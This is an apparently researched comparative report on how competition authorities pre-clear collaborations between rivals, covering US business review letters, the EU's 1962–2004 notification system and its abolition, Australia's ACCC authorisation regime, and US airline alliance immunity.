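The Justice Department received 16 requests for business reviews in fiscal 1970 and 14 in 1971. The later figures below come from its *Antitrust Division Workload Statistics* for FY 1980–1989, 1990–1999, 1999–2008, 2010–2019 and 2015–2024, which do not cover 2009.

| Fiscal years | Requests | Average per year | Favorable letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1989 | 229 | 23 | 198 |
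| 1990–1999 | 211 | 21 | 130 |
| 2000–2008 | 68 | 8 | 47 |
| 2010–2019 | 33 | 3 | 15 |
| 2020–2024 | 11 | 2 | 9 |

Business review requests peaked at 49 in fiscal 1995. Eight of the 11 requests in the table's last row came in fiscal 2020, when the department promised seven-day answers to firms cooperating against COVID-19. From fiscal 2022 to 2024 it received two requests and issued no favorable letter. It has since invited AI developers to raise their antitrust concerns with it, but few of its current staff are likely to have handled many business reviews.

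Since 1990 the Division has denied only 6 requests, while applicants have withdrawn 98. Some applicants had probably dropped their plans for business reasons. Others may have heard informally that the answer would be no and withdrawn before the Division put it in writing. The published letters therefore make the requests look better than they did to the Division's lawyers.

A rough estimate from the same tables is that requests stayed open for about 13 months on average in the 1990s, when the Division had about 23 open at the end of an average year and closed about 21 a year. The figures for the 2010s, about 3.7 open and 3.4 closed, give the same result. Dormant requests inflate this estimate, and a well-prepared applicant could get an answer much sooner, as the IEEE did in about four months. Even so, the average is far longer than 60 to 90 days.

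Requests may have fallen because companies learned enough from earlier letters and from the agencies' general guidelines of 2000. The drop from 13 requests in fiscal 2001 to 5 in 2002 fits that explanation but does not prove it. Lawyers may also have come to doubt that an assurance about enforcement was worth months of waiting and the disclosure of their clients' plans. In *Antitrust Division Historic Workload Statistics* (2025), the government's data catalog describes the workload statistics published in 2024 as the last, so outsiders will find it harder to see whether requests recovered after the agencies withdrew the guidelines.

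Parisi counted 134 FTC competition opinions on the agency's website, 119 of them about health care. The other 15 dated from 1984 to 2013 and ranged from petroleum to online advertising. The FTC's combined online list, which also includes consumer protection opinions, grew only from 384 in May 2024 to 387 in August 2026. Parisi blames the low use on the narrow conditions for getting an opinion, the FTC's limited means of gathering evidence and the lack of legal protection once an opinion is issued.

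### The 2000 guidelines, their withdrawal and the 2026 inquiry

For 24 years, firms that did not want to ask for a letter could consult the Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors, which the two agencies issued in April 2000. Under the guidelines' safety zone, the agencies would ordinarily not challenge a collaboration if the participants and their venture together held no more than 20 percent of each affected market. Three firms with shares of 5, 6 and 8 percent could therefore plan a joint project with little fear of a government suit. The zone did not cover agreements that were per se illegal, agreements that the agencies would challenge without a detailed market analysis, or collaborations that amounted to mergers.

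When the agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, they offered no replacement and argued that the safety zones had no basis in the antitrust statutes. ICLE rightly replies that the agencies never presented the zones as a change in the law and used them only to tell firms where they would spend their time. Melissa Holyoak, then an FTC commissioner, dissented from the withdrawal and warned that businesses would be left "grasping in the dark". Her colleague Andrew Ferguson, who has since become the FTC's chairman, also argued that businesses needed predictable guidance.

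In a joint inquiry in February 2026 (docket ATR-2026-0001), the agencies asked which topics needed more guidance, such as joint licensing and new technologies. They took comments until April 24. In March, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Antitrust Division, said the department was considering bringing back the old guidelines (Eichelberger 2026, *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*).

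ICLE asked the agencies to restore the 20 percent zone and add one of 25 percent for joint research and development, the threshold the European Union adopted in 2023. It argues that research deserves a higher threshold because other firms learn from the results, so the company that pays for the work captures only part of the benefit. It wants a two-year grace period for ventures that outgrow the limit, so that success does not immediately put them at risk. It also calls for safe harbors for sharing AI training data and cyber threat intelligence, and for favorable treatment of safety standards that are open to all firms on equal terms.

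Market-share zones work best for small collaborators, and the largest AI developers together would probably exceed either threshold. A pacing agreement among smaller developers could still fall outside the zone if the agencies regarded it as a plain restriction on output, because ICLE would keep the old exceptions. The agencies had not finished the new guidelines by July 2026. The guidelines might help more by explaining how the agencies would treat joint safety testing or shared incident reports by firms of any size.

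## The European Union's notification system and why it was abolished, 1962 to 2004

A favorable letter from the Justice Department or the FTC does not bind a court, but from 1962 to 2004 firms in Western Europe could apply for a formal exemption that national courts had to respect. They submitted tens of thousands of agreements in the first few years. Only the European Commission, the executive of what is now the European Union, could grant exemptions.

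### A ban and four conditions

Article 101(1) of the EU's governing treaty prohibits agreements between firms that may affect trade between member states and whose object or effect is to prevent, restrict or distort competition. Article 101(2) makes such agreements void, so no party can enforce one in court. Both rules date from the 1957 Treaty of Rome, where they were part of Article 85. That article was renumbered as Article 81 in 1999 and Article 101 in 2009.

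Article 101(3) lifts the ban from an agreement that meets all of four conditions:

1. It improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the resulting benefit.
3. It contains only restrictions that are indispensable to achieving that benefit.
4. It does not allow the firms to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

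Suppose two vaccine makers agree to pool their research on a new vaccine. Their agreement may well meet all four conditions. If they also agree on prices for the vaccines they already sell, it will fail the third, because they can do the research without agreeing on those prices. If nobody else makes that kind of vaccine, the agreement may fail the fourth, however good the research is.

According to the European Commission's *White Paper on Modernisation of the Rules Implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999), some national delegations negotiating the treaty wanted an agreement to be valid only once an authority had approved it, while others wanted any agreement that met these conditions to be valid from the start. They compromised on the words "may, however, be declared inapplicable" and left the choice to the Council, in which the member states' ministers legislate. In 1962 the Council chose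 to require approval.

### What a firm gained by notifying

The Council of the European Economic Community's *Regulation No 17* (1962) made notification voluntary, but a new agreement could not normally receive an exemption until the firms had notified it, and the exemption could not take effect before the notification date. The regulation excused a few types of agreement from this rule, including agreements whose sole object was to develop uniform standards and agreements on joint research whose results all the parties could use.

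Notifying also protected firms from fines. The Commission could fine a firm up to 10 percent of its annual turnover for breaking the ban, but not for conduct between the notification and the decision, as long as the firm kept to what it had described. The Commission could end that protection early only by telling the firms that, after a preliminary examination, it thought the ban applied and an exemption was not justified, which it rarely did.

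The protection covered only fines. Suppose two makers of industrial pumps agreed in January 1990 that each would stop making one size of pump and buy it from the other, and they notified the agreement in July. The Commission could exempt it from July at the earliest, so if the ban applied, the agreement would remain void for its first six months. If one firm broke the agreement in 1991, before the Commission had decided, the other could not count on a national court to enforce it, because national courts could apply the ban but could not grant an exemption. Firms waiting for an answer were safe from fines, unlike American shipping lines before 1984, but their contracts might not be valid.

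When the Commission granted an exemption, it had to set an expiry date and could attach conditions. It could later renew the exemption, or revoke or amend it if the underlying facts changed. If the firms had broken a condition, supplied incorrect information or abused the exemption, the Commission could revoke it retroactively, and the firms would lose protection for what they had already done.

### The backlog

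The rules for agreements that already existed in 1962 encouraged firms to notify almost everything. The regulation initially set a deadline of August 1, 1962, for most of these agreements. Firms that met the deadline could get an exemption covering the period before they notified, and were protected from fines for that period. If an agreement did not meet the conditions for exemption, the firms could amend or drop it, and the Commission could limit how far the ban applied to the past. A firm with many distribution contracts was safer notifying them all than guessing which ones mattered.

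By 1967 the Commission had accumulated 37,450 cases, too many to decide formally. For each exemption it had to publish a summary for outsiders to comment on, hear the firms, consult a committee of national officials and publish the decision. By the late 1990s it was publishing both the summary and the decision in 11 languages.

On average, 6 percent of the antitrust cases that the Commission closed from 1988 to 1998 ended in a formal decision. The Commission closed 582 antitrust cases in 1999 and 379 in 2000, according to figures published by the OECD. If the same 6 percent applied, it issued about 35 formal decisions in 1999 and 23 in 2000. The table compares the 1967 backlog with the rates of the late 1990s.

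| How the Commission closed cases | Cases a year | Years needed for 37,450 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Formal decisions, 1999 estimate | 35 | 1,070 |
| Informal letters, upper figure for the late 1990s | 200 | 187 |
| All antitrust cases closed in 1999 | 582 | 64 |

These figures assume that no new cases arrive, so they make the system look better than it was. Doubling or tripling the staff would not have helped much. In 1998 the Commission had about 153 officials working on mergers, restrictive agreements and abuses of dominance, and dividing the 1967 backlog among them would have given each one 245 files.

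### Comfort letters, block exemptions and minor agreements

From the early 1970s, the Commission closed most notifications with a comfort letter, a short letter signed by a director in its competition department. The director stated either that the agreement fell outside the ban or that it fell under the ban but met the conditions for exemption. Officials could send these letters without involving the committee and, in most cases, without publishing anything or inviting comments. By the late 1990s they were sending 150 to 200 a year. They closed more than 90 percent of notifications informally, by letter or by filing the papers without further action. The official notification form, which Lexploria reproduces, included the question "Would you be satisfied with a comfort letter?"

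In 1980, in a case about the perfume company Lancôme, the European Court of Justice held that a comfort letter was not an exemption and did not bind national courts, which could treat it only as one fact among others. A firm with a comfort letter was therefore in much the same position as an American firm with a business review letter. It was worse off in one respect if its letter conceded that the agreement restricted competition, because a national judge who agreed with the Commission that the agreement deserved an exemption still had no power to grant one. The judge could, however, order temporary measures and ask the Commission for information, as the 1991 *Delimitis* ruling made clear.

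Block exemptions gave firms much firmer protection. A block exemption is a regulation that exempts every agreement of a described type, so firms do not have to file anything and courts are bound by it. The Council first gave the Commission power to issue them in 1965. By 1999 eight were in force, covering exclusive distribution, exclusive purchasing, car dealerships, franchising, technology licenses, specialisation, joint research and insurance. Their main fault was rigidity, because they listed the clauses that a contract could contain and firms wrote their contracts to fit the list. The Commission itself called this a straitjacket. In the late 1990s it began to replace them with broader exemptions that covered every clause except a few prohibited ones, as long as the firms' market share stayed below a threshold.

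In 1970 the Commission also issued a notice that the ban did not cover agreements with only a negligible effect on trade or competition, and it updated the notice in 1977, 1986 and 1997. It had introduced the idea in 1964, in its first formal decision under the ban, and the Court of Justice had accepted it in 1969. The notice was only the Commission's opinion, but because of it many small firms no longer saw a reason to notify.

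Some block exemptions contained a small filing regime. If a contract included a restriction that the regulation neither allowed nor prohibited, the firms could notify the contract to the Commission, and it was exempt unless the Commission objected within six months.

These measures greatly reduced the number of filings, but notifications still made up 58 percent of the Commission's new antitrust cases from 1988 to 1998. Complaints accounted for another 29 percent, and the Commission opened only 13 percent on its own initiative.

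### The case for abolition

In its White Paper of April 1999, the Commission proposed abolishing notification. The Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, had warned in 1961 that the system would overwhelm officials with paperwork. The Commission now conceded that the committee had been right, citing the 13 percent figure as proof. Its officials were spending their time on agreements that firms chose to show them, while the worst cartels operated in secret.

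In more than 35 years, the Commission issued only nine decisions prohibiting a notified agreement that nobody had complained about, which is fewer than one for every 4,000 cases in the 1967 backlog alone. This is good evidence that notification did not uncover cartels, since firms that fix prices have no reason to report it. It is weaker evidence that the review achieved nothing, because the count excludes agreements that drew a complaint and those that firms changed or dropped after officials raised doubts. Some firms may also have written milder contracts because they knew an official would read them.

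Firms could also use notification to delay lawsuits. A company sued in a national court could notify its agreement to the Commission, and the judge might then suspend the case, since only the Commission could decide whether the agreement deserved an exemption. If the Commission opened its own proceedings, national competition authorities lost their power to act. In 1997 the Commission announced that it would not give priority to notifications made mainly to delay lawsuits, which saved its staff some work but did not help claimants.

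The EU's approaching enlargement made the problem more urgent. In a memorandum on its proposal for a new regulation, reproduced by EU Monitor, the Commission predicted that notification would be "completely unsustainable" in a union of 25 or more members.

The Commission considered several ways to keep the system and rejected them all. Simpler procedures would have let it issue more formal decisions, but better decisions would have attracted more notifications. It also considered extending the six-month rule to all agreements, as the United States had done for shipping lines in 1984. It rejected this because it expected the prospect of automatic approval to strongly encourage companies to notify, and it did not have the staff to examine so many agreements in time. This objection depends on the number of notifications. The US Federal Maritime Commission receives a few agreements a month from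 one industry, whereas the European system was open to every industry in 15 countries.

A third option was to share the power of exemption with national authorities. Germany's competition agency, the Federal Cartel Office, had proposed a version in 1998 under which each case would go to the authority of the country where it had the most effect. The Commission answered that this would spread notifications among authorities without reducing their number, and that a national authority's decision was enforceable only in its own territory.

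### The objections

The strongest resistance came from Germany, where the law had required official authorisation for agreements between competitors since 1957. The Monopolies Commission, which advises the German government on competition, opposed the plan in 1999, as did leading German scholars of competition law. They argued partly from the treaty's wording, which said the ban "may be declared inapplicable". In their view, this meant that someone had to make a declaration, and the Council could not abolish that step without amending the treaty. The European Commission replied that the negotiators had chosen those words because they allowed either system. Its account of the drafting is plausible, and the Council accepted it.

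The critics also feared that the ban would become weaker in practice. Firms with a restrictive agreement had previously had to come forward and justify it, but under the new system they could decide for themselves that they met the four conditions and carry on until someone caught them. Officials and the public would also no longer see the kinds of agreements that firms had previously disclosed. The public had seen little anyway, because the Commission rarely published anything before sending a comfort letter, but the Commission's own officials had at least read the files.

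Businesses had more mixed views. Many companies were glad to be rid of the cost of notifying, which the Commission admitted was heavy, especially for medium-sized firms. But they worried about legal certainty, the ability to know beforehand whether an agreement is lawful, because the four conditions are open-ended and a firm that misjudges them can face a large fine. The Commission argued that its decisions and the courts' rulings had made the conditions much clearer since 1962. It also argued that firms would gain certainty in one way, because they could enforce a lawful contract from the day they signed it.

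The Commission had the better argument on the main point, since most firms that notified never received the binding decision that made the system attractive in theory. Abolition did remove their protection from fines while they waited, which had been worth most to firms with the most doubtful agreements. Mondaq's commentary *Regulation 1/2003* predicted that the Commission would need to spend heavily to keep interpretation uniform, because authorities, courts and businesses in the ten new member states had little experience of the EU rules.

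In the White Paper, the Commission proposed one exception to the abolition of notification, which was compulsory advance review for some large production joint ventures. It argued that firms that have combined factories and invested heavily are hard to separate afterwards. The final regulation did not include this exception.

### Firms judge for themselves

The Council of the European Union adopted the new system in December 2002 because, according to the preamble to its *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2002), notification kept the Commission from concentrating on the most serious infringements and imposed considerable costs on firms. The regulation applied from May 1, 2004, the day the ten new members joined. Since then an agreement that meets the four conditions has been lawful without any decision, and national courts and competition authorities can apply the conditions as well as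 the ban. A firm that relies on the conditions has to prove that its agreement meets them.

The Commission's workload was already shifting. Its *XXXIIIrd Report on Competition Policy* (2004) records 262 new antitrust cases in 2003, of which 97 were the Commission's own investigations and 94 came from complaints. The other 71 were presumably notifications, which had fallen by about a quarter in a year. The Commission's own investigations made up 37 percent of new cases, compared with 13 percent in the earlier decade. That share rose mostly because there were fewer other cases, as the number of investigations had risen only slightly.

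Between May 2004 and August 2024 the Commission adopted 225 enforcement decisions, or about 11 a year, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024). It imposed more than €42 billion in fines under the new regulation, of which the EU courts upheld about €37 billion, according to riskcompliance.biz's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework*. The end of notification probably helped enforcement, as the Commission claimed in its *Report on the functioning of Regulation 1/2003* (2009). But it was not the only cause, because in 1996 the Commission had also begun to reduce fines for cartel members who confessed, and many of its later cases started with a confession.

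The Commission evaluated the regulation again in 2024 and found that ending notification had significantly cut costs for itself and for business and that the transition had been smooth, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Regulation 1/2003*. The Commission was judging its own reform, although it relied partly on consultation with outsiders. A consultation also cannot count the useful agreements that cautious firms never made. There are probably fewer of these in Europe than there would be in the United States, because a European firm that misjudges the law owes its victims compensation rather than treble damages.

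Later court rulings show how much of the risk now falls on firms. In 2011, in a case involving a Polish telephone company, the Court of Justice held that a national competition authority cannot formally declare that a firm has complied with the EU rules, only that the authority has no grounds for action. Two years later, in a case involving the freight company Schenker, the Court held that firms could not escape a fine by showing that a lawyer, or even a national authority, had assured them that their conduct was legal. Firms therefore have strong reasons to stay within the block exemptions, where the law is clearest, and to avoid unusual forms of cooperation that no exemption covers.

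Few people want notification back. Since July 2025, when the Commission opened a public consultation on reforming the 2003 regulation, its power to search company premises and computers has drawn much more debate than notification, according to Mondaq's *A New Dawn For Dawn Raids?*. The regulation still gives the Commission two ways to reassure firms about a novel agreement. It can formally declare, on its own initiative, that the ban does not apply, though it has never done so. It can also send an informal guidance letter, a practice it revived only in the 2020s.

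## Authorisation and notification in Australia, 1974 to today

Australia kept its own version of individual exemptions while Europe was giving them up. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which also pursues cartels and reviews mergers, now holds this power. It can grant immunity to almost any agreement between rivals if the firms apply first and persuade it that the public will gain. The power dates from the Trade Practices Act of 1974, which became the Competition and Consumer Act in 2010, according to *Competition and Consumer Act 2010 (Cth)* on the legal reference website Australian Competition Law.

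Australian law calls this immunity an authorisation. While it lasts, the conduct it describes does not breach the provisions it names, so neither the ACCC nor a private plaintiff can win a suit under them. The power, set out in Australian Competition Law's *Competition and Consumer Act 2010 (Cth) Section 88*, covers conduct to which the competition rules "would or might apply". Applicants therefore don't have to concede that their plan is illegal, and the ACCC decides only whether the plan should be free to go ahead, without ruling on its legality.

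### From application to final decision

Any one of the firms can apply on behalf of all of them, and an industry association can apply on behalf of its members. The ACCC encourages firms to talk to its staff before applying and will look at a draft application. The fee is A$7,500 for a new authorisation and A$2,500 to replace an existing one, and the ACCC may waive it for hardship.

The ACCC puts the application on a public register, along with submissions and, later, the outcome. Firms can ask it to keep confidential material off the register, but they must supply a public version with enough detail for outsiders to comment on. The ACCC then invites submissions from interested people and can ask the applicant, or anyone else, for more information. It must take into account whatever arrives by the deadline and may ignore anything later.

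The ACCC then issues a draft determination stating whether it plans to grant or deny the application, what conditions it would attach, and why. The applicant and its opponents can respond in writing and can request a conference, where all sides put their views directly to one of the agency's commissioners. After that, the ACCC issues its final determination, again with written reasons.

The draft gives firms a chance to strengthen a weak case. The Australian Energy Market Operator, which runs the country's main electricity markets, wanted to coordinate the timing of system works with power companies. This meant sharing information about the works, and a generator that knows when its rivals will be offline can charge more. The ACCC proposed in its draft to refuse. The operator then provided more evidence of past benefits and explained that it would also use the industry forums to manage emergencies.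 According to ACCC and AER (2024), the agency's joint annual report with the Australian Energy Regulator, the draft refusal was "finely balanced", and the ACCC eventually approved the plan with conditions against anticompetitive behavior and unequal access to information.

An unfavourable draft decision can also lead applicants to withdraw. In 2022 the drug companies Juno, Celgene and Natco sought authorisation to settle a patent dispute, but withdrew their application when the ACCC proposed to deny it, according to Australian Competition Law's *Authorisation and notification*. A count of formal refusals therefore misses some of the plans that officials stopped, as it does with American business review letters.

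### The six-month limit

The ACCC has six months to decide an application. If it misses the deadline, the law treats the authorisation as granted. *Competition and Consumer Act 2010 (Cth) Section 90*, as published by Australian Competition Law, allows up to six more months, but only if the ACCC has already issued a draft decision and the applicant agrees. A conference extends the deadline by roughly the time between the first request for one and a week after it ends. A contested case can therefore run for more than a year.

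This makes Australia's approval regime work like a filing regime at the deadline. But the ACCC is in a much stronger position than the US Federal Maritime Commission, which must win in court to stop a shipping agreement. If the ACCC still has doubts as the deadline approaches, it can refuse authorisation, so it is risky for an applicant to reject an extension.

Mergers had the opposite default. If the ACCC had not decided within 90 days, or a longer period the applicant had agreed to, the merger counted as refused. Applicants often gave it more time. Gilbert + Tobin's *Merger Control Australia 2024* (2024) notes that the cash-transport firms Armaguard and Prosegur waited 259 days for approval of their merger in June 2023, the longest such review up to then. Merger authorisation has since ended. Under an amending act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024), the last day to apply was June 30,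 2025, and mergers now go through a separate notification system.

Immunity usually starts 21 days after a favorable final determination, to leave time for an appeal. An appeal can delay it further, so an opponent can hold up a plan that the ACCC has approved.

### How the ACCC weighs benefits and harms

The test for authorisation depends on the rule that the conduct might break. If the rule forbids only conduct that substantially lessens competition, firms can get authorisation by showing either that their conduct would not have that effect or that its likely benefit to the public would outweigh the likely harm (the net public benefit test). If the law forbids the conduct outright, as it does price-fixing, secondary boycotts and a supplier's control of resale prices, only the net public benefit test is available. In both cases, the firms must show that they meet the test.

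The ACCC compares two futures, one with the agreement and one without it. Suppose paint makers agree to add the same charge to every tin and spend the money on collecting leftover paint. They have fixed part of their prices, so they need to show a net public benefit. The charge costs buyers A$4 million a year, and the scheme prevents A$9 million of pollution damage. But local councils would have prevented A$3 million of that damage anyway, so the agreement's benefit is A$6 million. That is more than the charge costs buyers, so the ACCC can authorise the agreement. If the councils would have prevented A$6 million, the benefit would be only A$3 million, and the ACCC would have to refuse.

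Real applications seldom come with such exact figures, so much depends on judgment. The law barely defines a public benefit. In 1976 the tribunal that hears appeals described it as "anything of value to the community generally", and officials have since counted economic efficiency, fairer treatment of weak businesses by strong ones, and cheap ways of settling disputes. The engineers whose safety defense the US Supreme Court refused to hear in 1978 could have presented it in Australia, though they would still have had to prove it.

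On paper at least, the test for cartel clauses until 2017 let the ACCC count any benefit to the public but only the harm from reduced competition. The present wording covers any detriment to the public. The 2017 reform also replaced the differing tests and separate applications for different parts of the Act.

Three decisions show this weighing in practice. Bakers Delight, a largely franchised bakery chain, wanted to build a system of price tiers for promotional products into its new tills. The ACCC refused to authorise this in 2023–24. It thought the system would keep franchisees from setting their own prices to suit their local markets, and that their survival might depend on being able to do so.

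The ACCC did authorise cooperation on AdBlue, but with strict limits. AdBlue is a fluid that modern diesel engines need, and export restrictions in late 2021 led to a worldwide shortage of the urea used to make it. Australian manufacturers wanted to keep cooperating on supplies under an arrangement the ACCC had first authorised in April 2022. Their request described the cooperation so broadly that it could have covered much more than emergency planning. In October 2023 the ACCC authorised a narrower version for four years. The companies may cooperate only to secure enough urea or fluid and to decide who gets it first, and only under government oversight, with further conditions to make their coordination visible.

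In April 2026 the ACCC proposed to refuse authorisation for members of Screen Producers Australia, who make television programs and films, to negotiate as a group with broadcasters and streaming services. According to Australian Competition Law's *ACCC issues draft determination in Screen Producers Australia collective negotiation authorisation application* (2026), the agency accepted that some producers would benefit, but thought group bargaining could make it harder for some producers and buyers to agree on particular contracts. It was not satisfied that the benefits would outweigh that harm. The final decision was due in June.

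Other bargaining groups were more successful in 2026. In April the ACCC allowed Countrywide Australasia to bargain collectively with suppliers, according to its *News centre* page, and it authorised members of the Australian Hotels Association to do the same until July 2, 2036, according to Australian Competition Law. The hotels' term is about ten years, compared with four for AdBlue, perhaps because the ACCC expects little to change for the hotels, whereas a supply emergency may pass.

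Immunity depends on complying with the conditions of an authorisation. If the parties break a condition, the conduct automatically loses protection under the Act and the ordinary law applies again. The ACCC can also start proceedings to revoke an authorisation if the parties breached a condition or gave it materially false information, or if circumstances have changed. The automatic loss of protection is more useful to a private plaintiff because it does not depend on the ACCC acting first.

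### Review by the Competition Tribunal

Applicants who lose can seek review by the Australian Competition Tribunal, as can opponents with a sufficient interest in the matter. This right covers decisions to grant, refuse, change or revoke an authorisation, according to the text in Australian Competition Law's *Competition and Consumer Act 2010 (Cth) Section 101*. In ordinary cases the Tribunal rehears the matter and makes its own decision, so firms can challenge the merits as well as the procedure.

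The Tribunal used that freedom in 2004, when it allowed an alliance between Qantas and Air New Zealand that the ACCC had refused. In 2007 it largely upheld a condition requiring drug companies to publish what they spent on events for doctors. The ACCC had attached the condition when it approved the industry's code of conduct, and the condition had become the main point of dispute.

The Tribunal also overruled the ACCC on a merger of two banks, ANZ and Suncorp. The ACCC refused authorisation in August 2023, after 245 days, because it feared less competition in home loans and in lending to farms and small businesses in Queensland. The Tribunal authorised the deal in February 2024, about 14 months after the application, on much the same evidence with some limited additions. The two expert bodies disagreed about whether the deal would substantially lessen competition, which many lawyers consider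 the firmer half of the test.

### Notification and class exemptions

For a few kinds of conduct, the Act reverses the burden of proof. Firms can notify the ACCC of exclusive dealing (for example, supplying a shop only if it also buys from a named company), minimum resale prices, or collective bargaining by small businesses. The notice protects them, in some cases after a short wait, until the ACCC revokes it. To do so, the ACCC must itself be satisfied that the conduct fails the competition and public benefit tests.

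| | Authorisation | Notification | Class exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | Almost any that may break the competition rules | Exclusive dealing, resale prices, small-business bargaining | A type that the ACCC has described in advance |
| Who must make the case | The firms | The ACCC, to remove protection | The ACCC, before issuing the exemption |
| If the ACCC does nothing | Immunity after six months, or after an agreed extension | Immunity continues | No exemption exists |
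| How it ends | Expiry, revocation or a broken condition | Revocation, or expiry in some cases | Expiry within ten years, or notice to a particular firm |

Co-operative Bulk Handling, the dominant grain handler in Western Australia, lost its protection this way. It had notified an arrangement that required growers who stored grain with it to use its transport to port as well. After the notice had protected the company for about three years, the ACCC concluded in 2011 that the arrangement harmed competition without enough public benefit to justify it. The Tribunal upheld the revocation in 2013. The ACCC acted because its view of the arrangement's effects had changed, not because the company had broken a condition.

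Notification therefore suits conduct that is usually harmless. It would be a poor fit for agreements that could do serious damage before officials understood them, so Australia sends most agreements between large competitors through authorisation.

Since 2017 the ACCC has been able to issue class exemptions, which resemble the EU's block exemptions. To issue one, it must be satisfied that a type of conduct either would not substantially lessen competition or would bring a net public benefit. It can attach limits, and no exemption may last more than ten years. It can also withdraw an exemption from a particular firm, with written reasons, if that firm's conduct would substantially lessen competition without a net public benefit.

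The best-known class exemption took effect in June 2021 and lets businesses with a turnover below A$10 million bargain as a group with a supplier or customer. They submit a short notice, pay no fee and need no individual decision. Franchisees of any size may use it to bargain with their franchisor. The exemption does not cover boycotts, so a group can ask for better terms, but its members can't agree to stop dealing with a supplier or customer that refuses. In emergencies the ACCC can act faster by granting interim authorisations. Since May 2026 it has also had a special power, which it used to respond to disruptions to shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

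### A small caseload

In the year to June 2024 the ACCC assessed 26 applications that did not concern mergers, or about two a month. The Federal Maritime Commission receives new agreements at roughly that rate from shipping alone, and the European backlog of the 1960s was far larger. Australia's economy is smaller, but incentives probably explain more of the difference. A European notification shielded firms from fines at once, but an Australian application gives no immunity for past conduct, and none for future conduct until the ACCC grants interim or final authorisation. A firm with a harmless agreement therefore has little reason to apply.

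Outright refusals seem to be uncommon, though the agency's annual report does not give enough information to establish the rate. It describes four of that year's non-merger decisions in some detail. The agency refused Bakers Delight's application and granted the other three with conditions. Those three came from the energy market operator, the AdBlue manufacturers, and a group of firms including Commonwealth Bank that planned to jointly hire assurance services to check mortgage aggregators, the companies that connect brokers with lenders. These four were presumably the harder cases, so conditions are likely to be less common among the other 22.

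The AdBlue application took at least 322 days, counting from the interim authorisation in November 2022 to the final one. Simpler applications should finish within six months. Even slow applications compare well with the US Justice Department's business reviews, which probably took longer on average and gave no immunity.

### Criticism of the public benefit test

Lawyers have long complained that the term "public benefit" is imprecise. Galexia argued in *Defining "public benefit"* (2007) that the Act gave very little guidance and that the principles developed by the ACCC and the Tribunal often lacked certainty. Tanwar notes in *Rethinking Green Antitrust* (2023) that critics of the test's breadth also object to its reliance on values-based judgment. An economist can estimate how much a price will rise, but deciding how large a reduction in packaging waste would justify that rise is closer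 to a political judgment.

The ACCC says that about a third of the applications it decided in 2024 claimed environmental benefits, and it has published a guide to environmental collaborations. A broad test also invites lobbying, since nearly every industry can describe its plan as good for the country. Parliament itself accepted some claims of this kind in the merger rules, which required the ACCC to treat a significant rise in the real value of exports, or the replacement of imports by Australian products, as a public benefit, although neither necessarily helps Australian consumers.

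The usual reply is that the procedure checks applicants' claims. Applicants sign a declaration that their submissions are true, and opponents can read and answer most of what they submit. The ACCC also warns in its *Application for minor variation form* (2026) that it will probably give less weight to statements without supporting evidence. The decisions support this reply to some extent. The agency did not simply accept the companies' description of their plan in the AdBlue case, and it required the energy market operator to produce evidence before it would approve anything. The ACCC also deals with every industry, which makes it less likely than a specialist regulator to adopt one industry's outlook.

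Confidentiality weakens this defense, because objectors cannot answer evidence they have not seen. The ACCC requires firms to justify each confidentiality claim, but its *Guidelines for excluding confidential information from the public register* (2026) allow both applicants and objectors to ask for information to be kept off the register. Outsiders often need the most sensitive material, such as costs and business plans, to test a claimed benefit.

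Another complaint is cost. A fee of A$7,500 is substantial for a group of farmers, though trivial for a bank, and advisers who can assemble evidence of public benefits may charge many times that. Shared applications, fee waivers and the free exemption for collective bargaining have solved much of the problem for small applicants. They do less for small objectors, who pay no fee but may need to hire an economist to dispute a large company's figures.

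## Airline alliances: immunity granted and withdrawn by a transport department, 1938 to 2026

In Australia, the competition agency decides whether rivals may cooperate. For international airlines, the United States gives that decision to the Department of Transportation, which must also protect the competitive position of American carriers. The Justice Department can only comment. Since 1993 the Transportation Department has allowed many airlines to set prices and schedules together, and in 2025 it tried to withdraw one of those permissions.

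### From the Civil Aeronautics Board to the Transportation Department

Congress put airlines under a federal regulator in 1938, which within two years became the Civil Aeronautics Board. The board controlled fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes. Airlines had to submit their agreements with one another to the board, and its approval automatically brought antitrust immunity, much as approval did for shipping lines under the 1916 Act.

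When Congress deregulated domestic flying in 1978, it separated antitrust immunity from approval, so the Civil Aeronautics Board could approve an agreement without exempting it from antitrust law. The board closed at the end of 1984, and its power over agreements passed to the Transportation Department. In 1986 the department approved two domestic mergers, Northwest with Republic and TWA with Ozark, over the Justice Department's objections. The Transportation Department lost its power over domestic deals at the start of 1989 but kept its power over international agreements.

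Many countries forbid foreigners to own their airlines, so carriers that cannot merge across borders form joint ventures instead. In some of these, which the industry calls "metal neutral", the partners share revenue regardless of whose plane carries the passenger. In January 1993 the department reviewed one of the earliest ventures to receive antitrust immunity, between Northwest and the Dutch airline KLM.

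### A two-step test

Airlines can choose whether to file an international agreement. If they do, the Secretary of Transportation first decides whether to approve it and then whether to grant antitrust immunity, under the U.S. Code's *Exemption from the antitrust laws* and the section that follows it.

At the first step, the Secretary must approve an agreement that is not "adverse to the public interest". If the agreement substantially reduces competition, the Secretary must reject it unless it meets a serious transportation need or achieves important public benefits that no materially less anticompetitive alternative could achieve. Opponents must prove that the agreement harms competition and that such an alternative exists. The airlines must prove the need or the benefits, which can include good relations with a foreign government. The Supreme Court accepted a similar test for shipping lines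 in 1968.

At the second step, the Secretary may grant immunity if the public interest requires it, and only as far as the airlines need it to go ahead. The department therefore asks which public benefits the airlines could deliver only with immunity. Airlines usually state that they will not carry out a joint venture without immunity, which is hard for an outsider to check.

The Secretary must grant immunity in only one situation, when he finds that an agreement substantially reduces competition but approves it because its benefits justify the harm. The requirement makes some sense, since such agreements are the most likely to lose in court.

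The department keeps a public docket for each application and must invite written comments from the Attorney General and the Secretary of State. It normally issues a tentative decision, called a show-cause order, then considers objections and issues a final order with its findings. The losing side can challenge that order in a federal appeals court.

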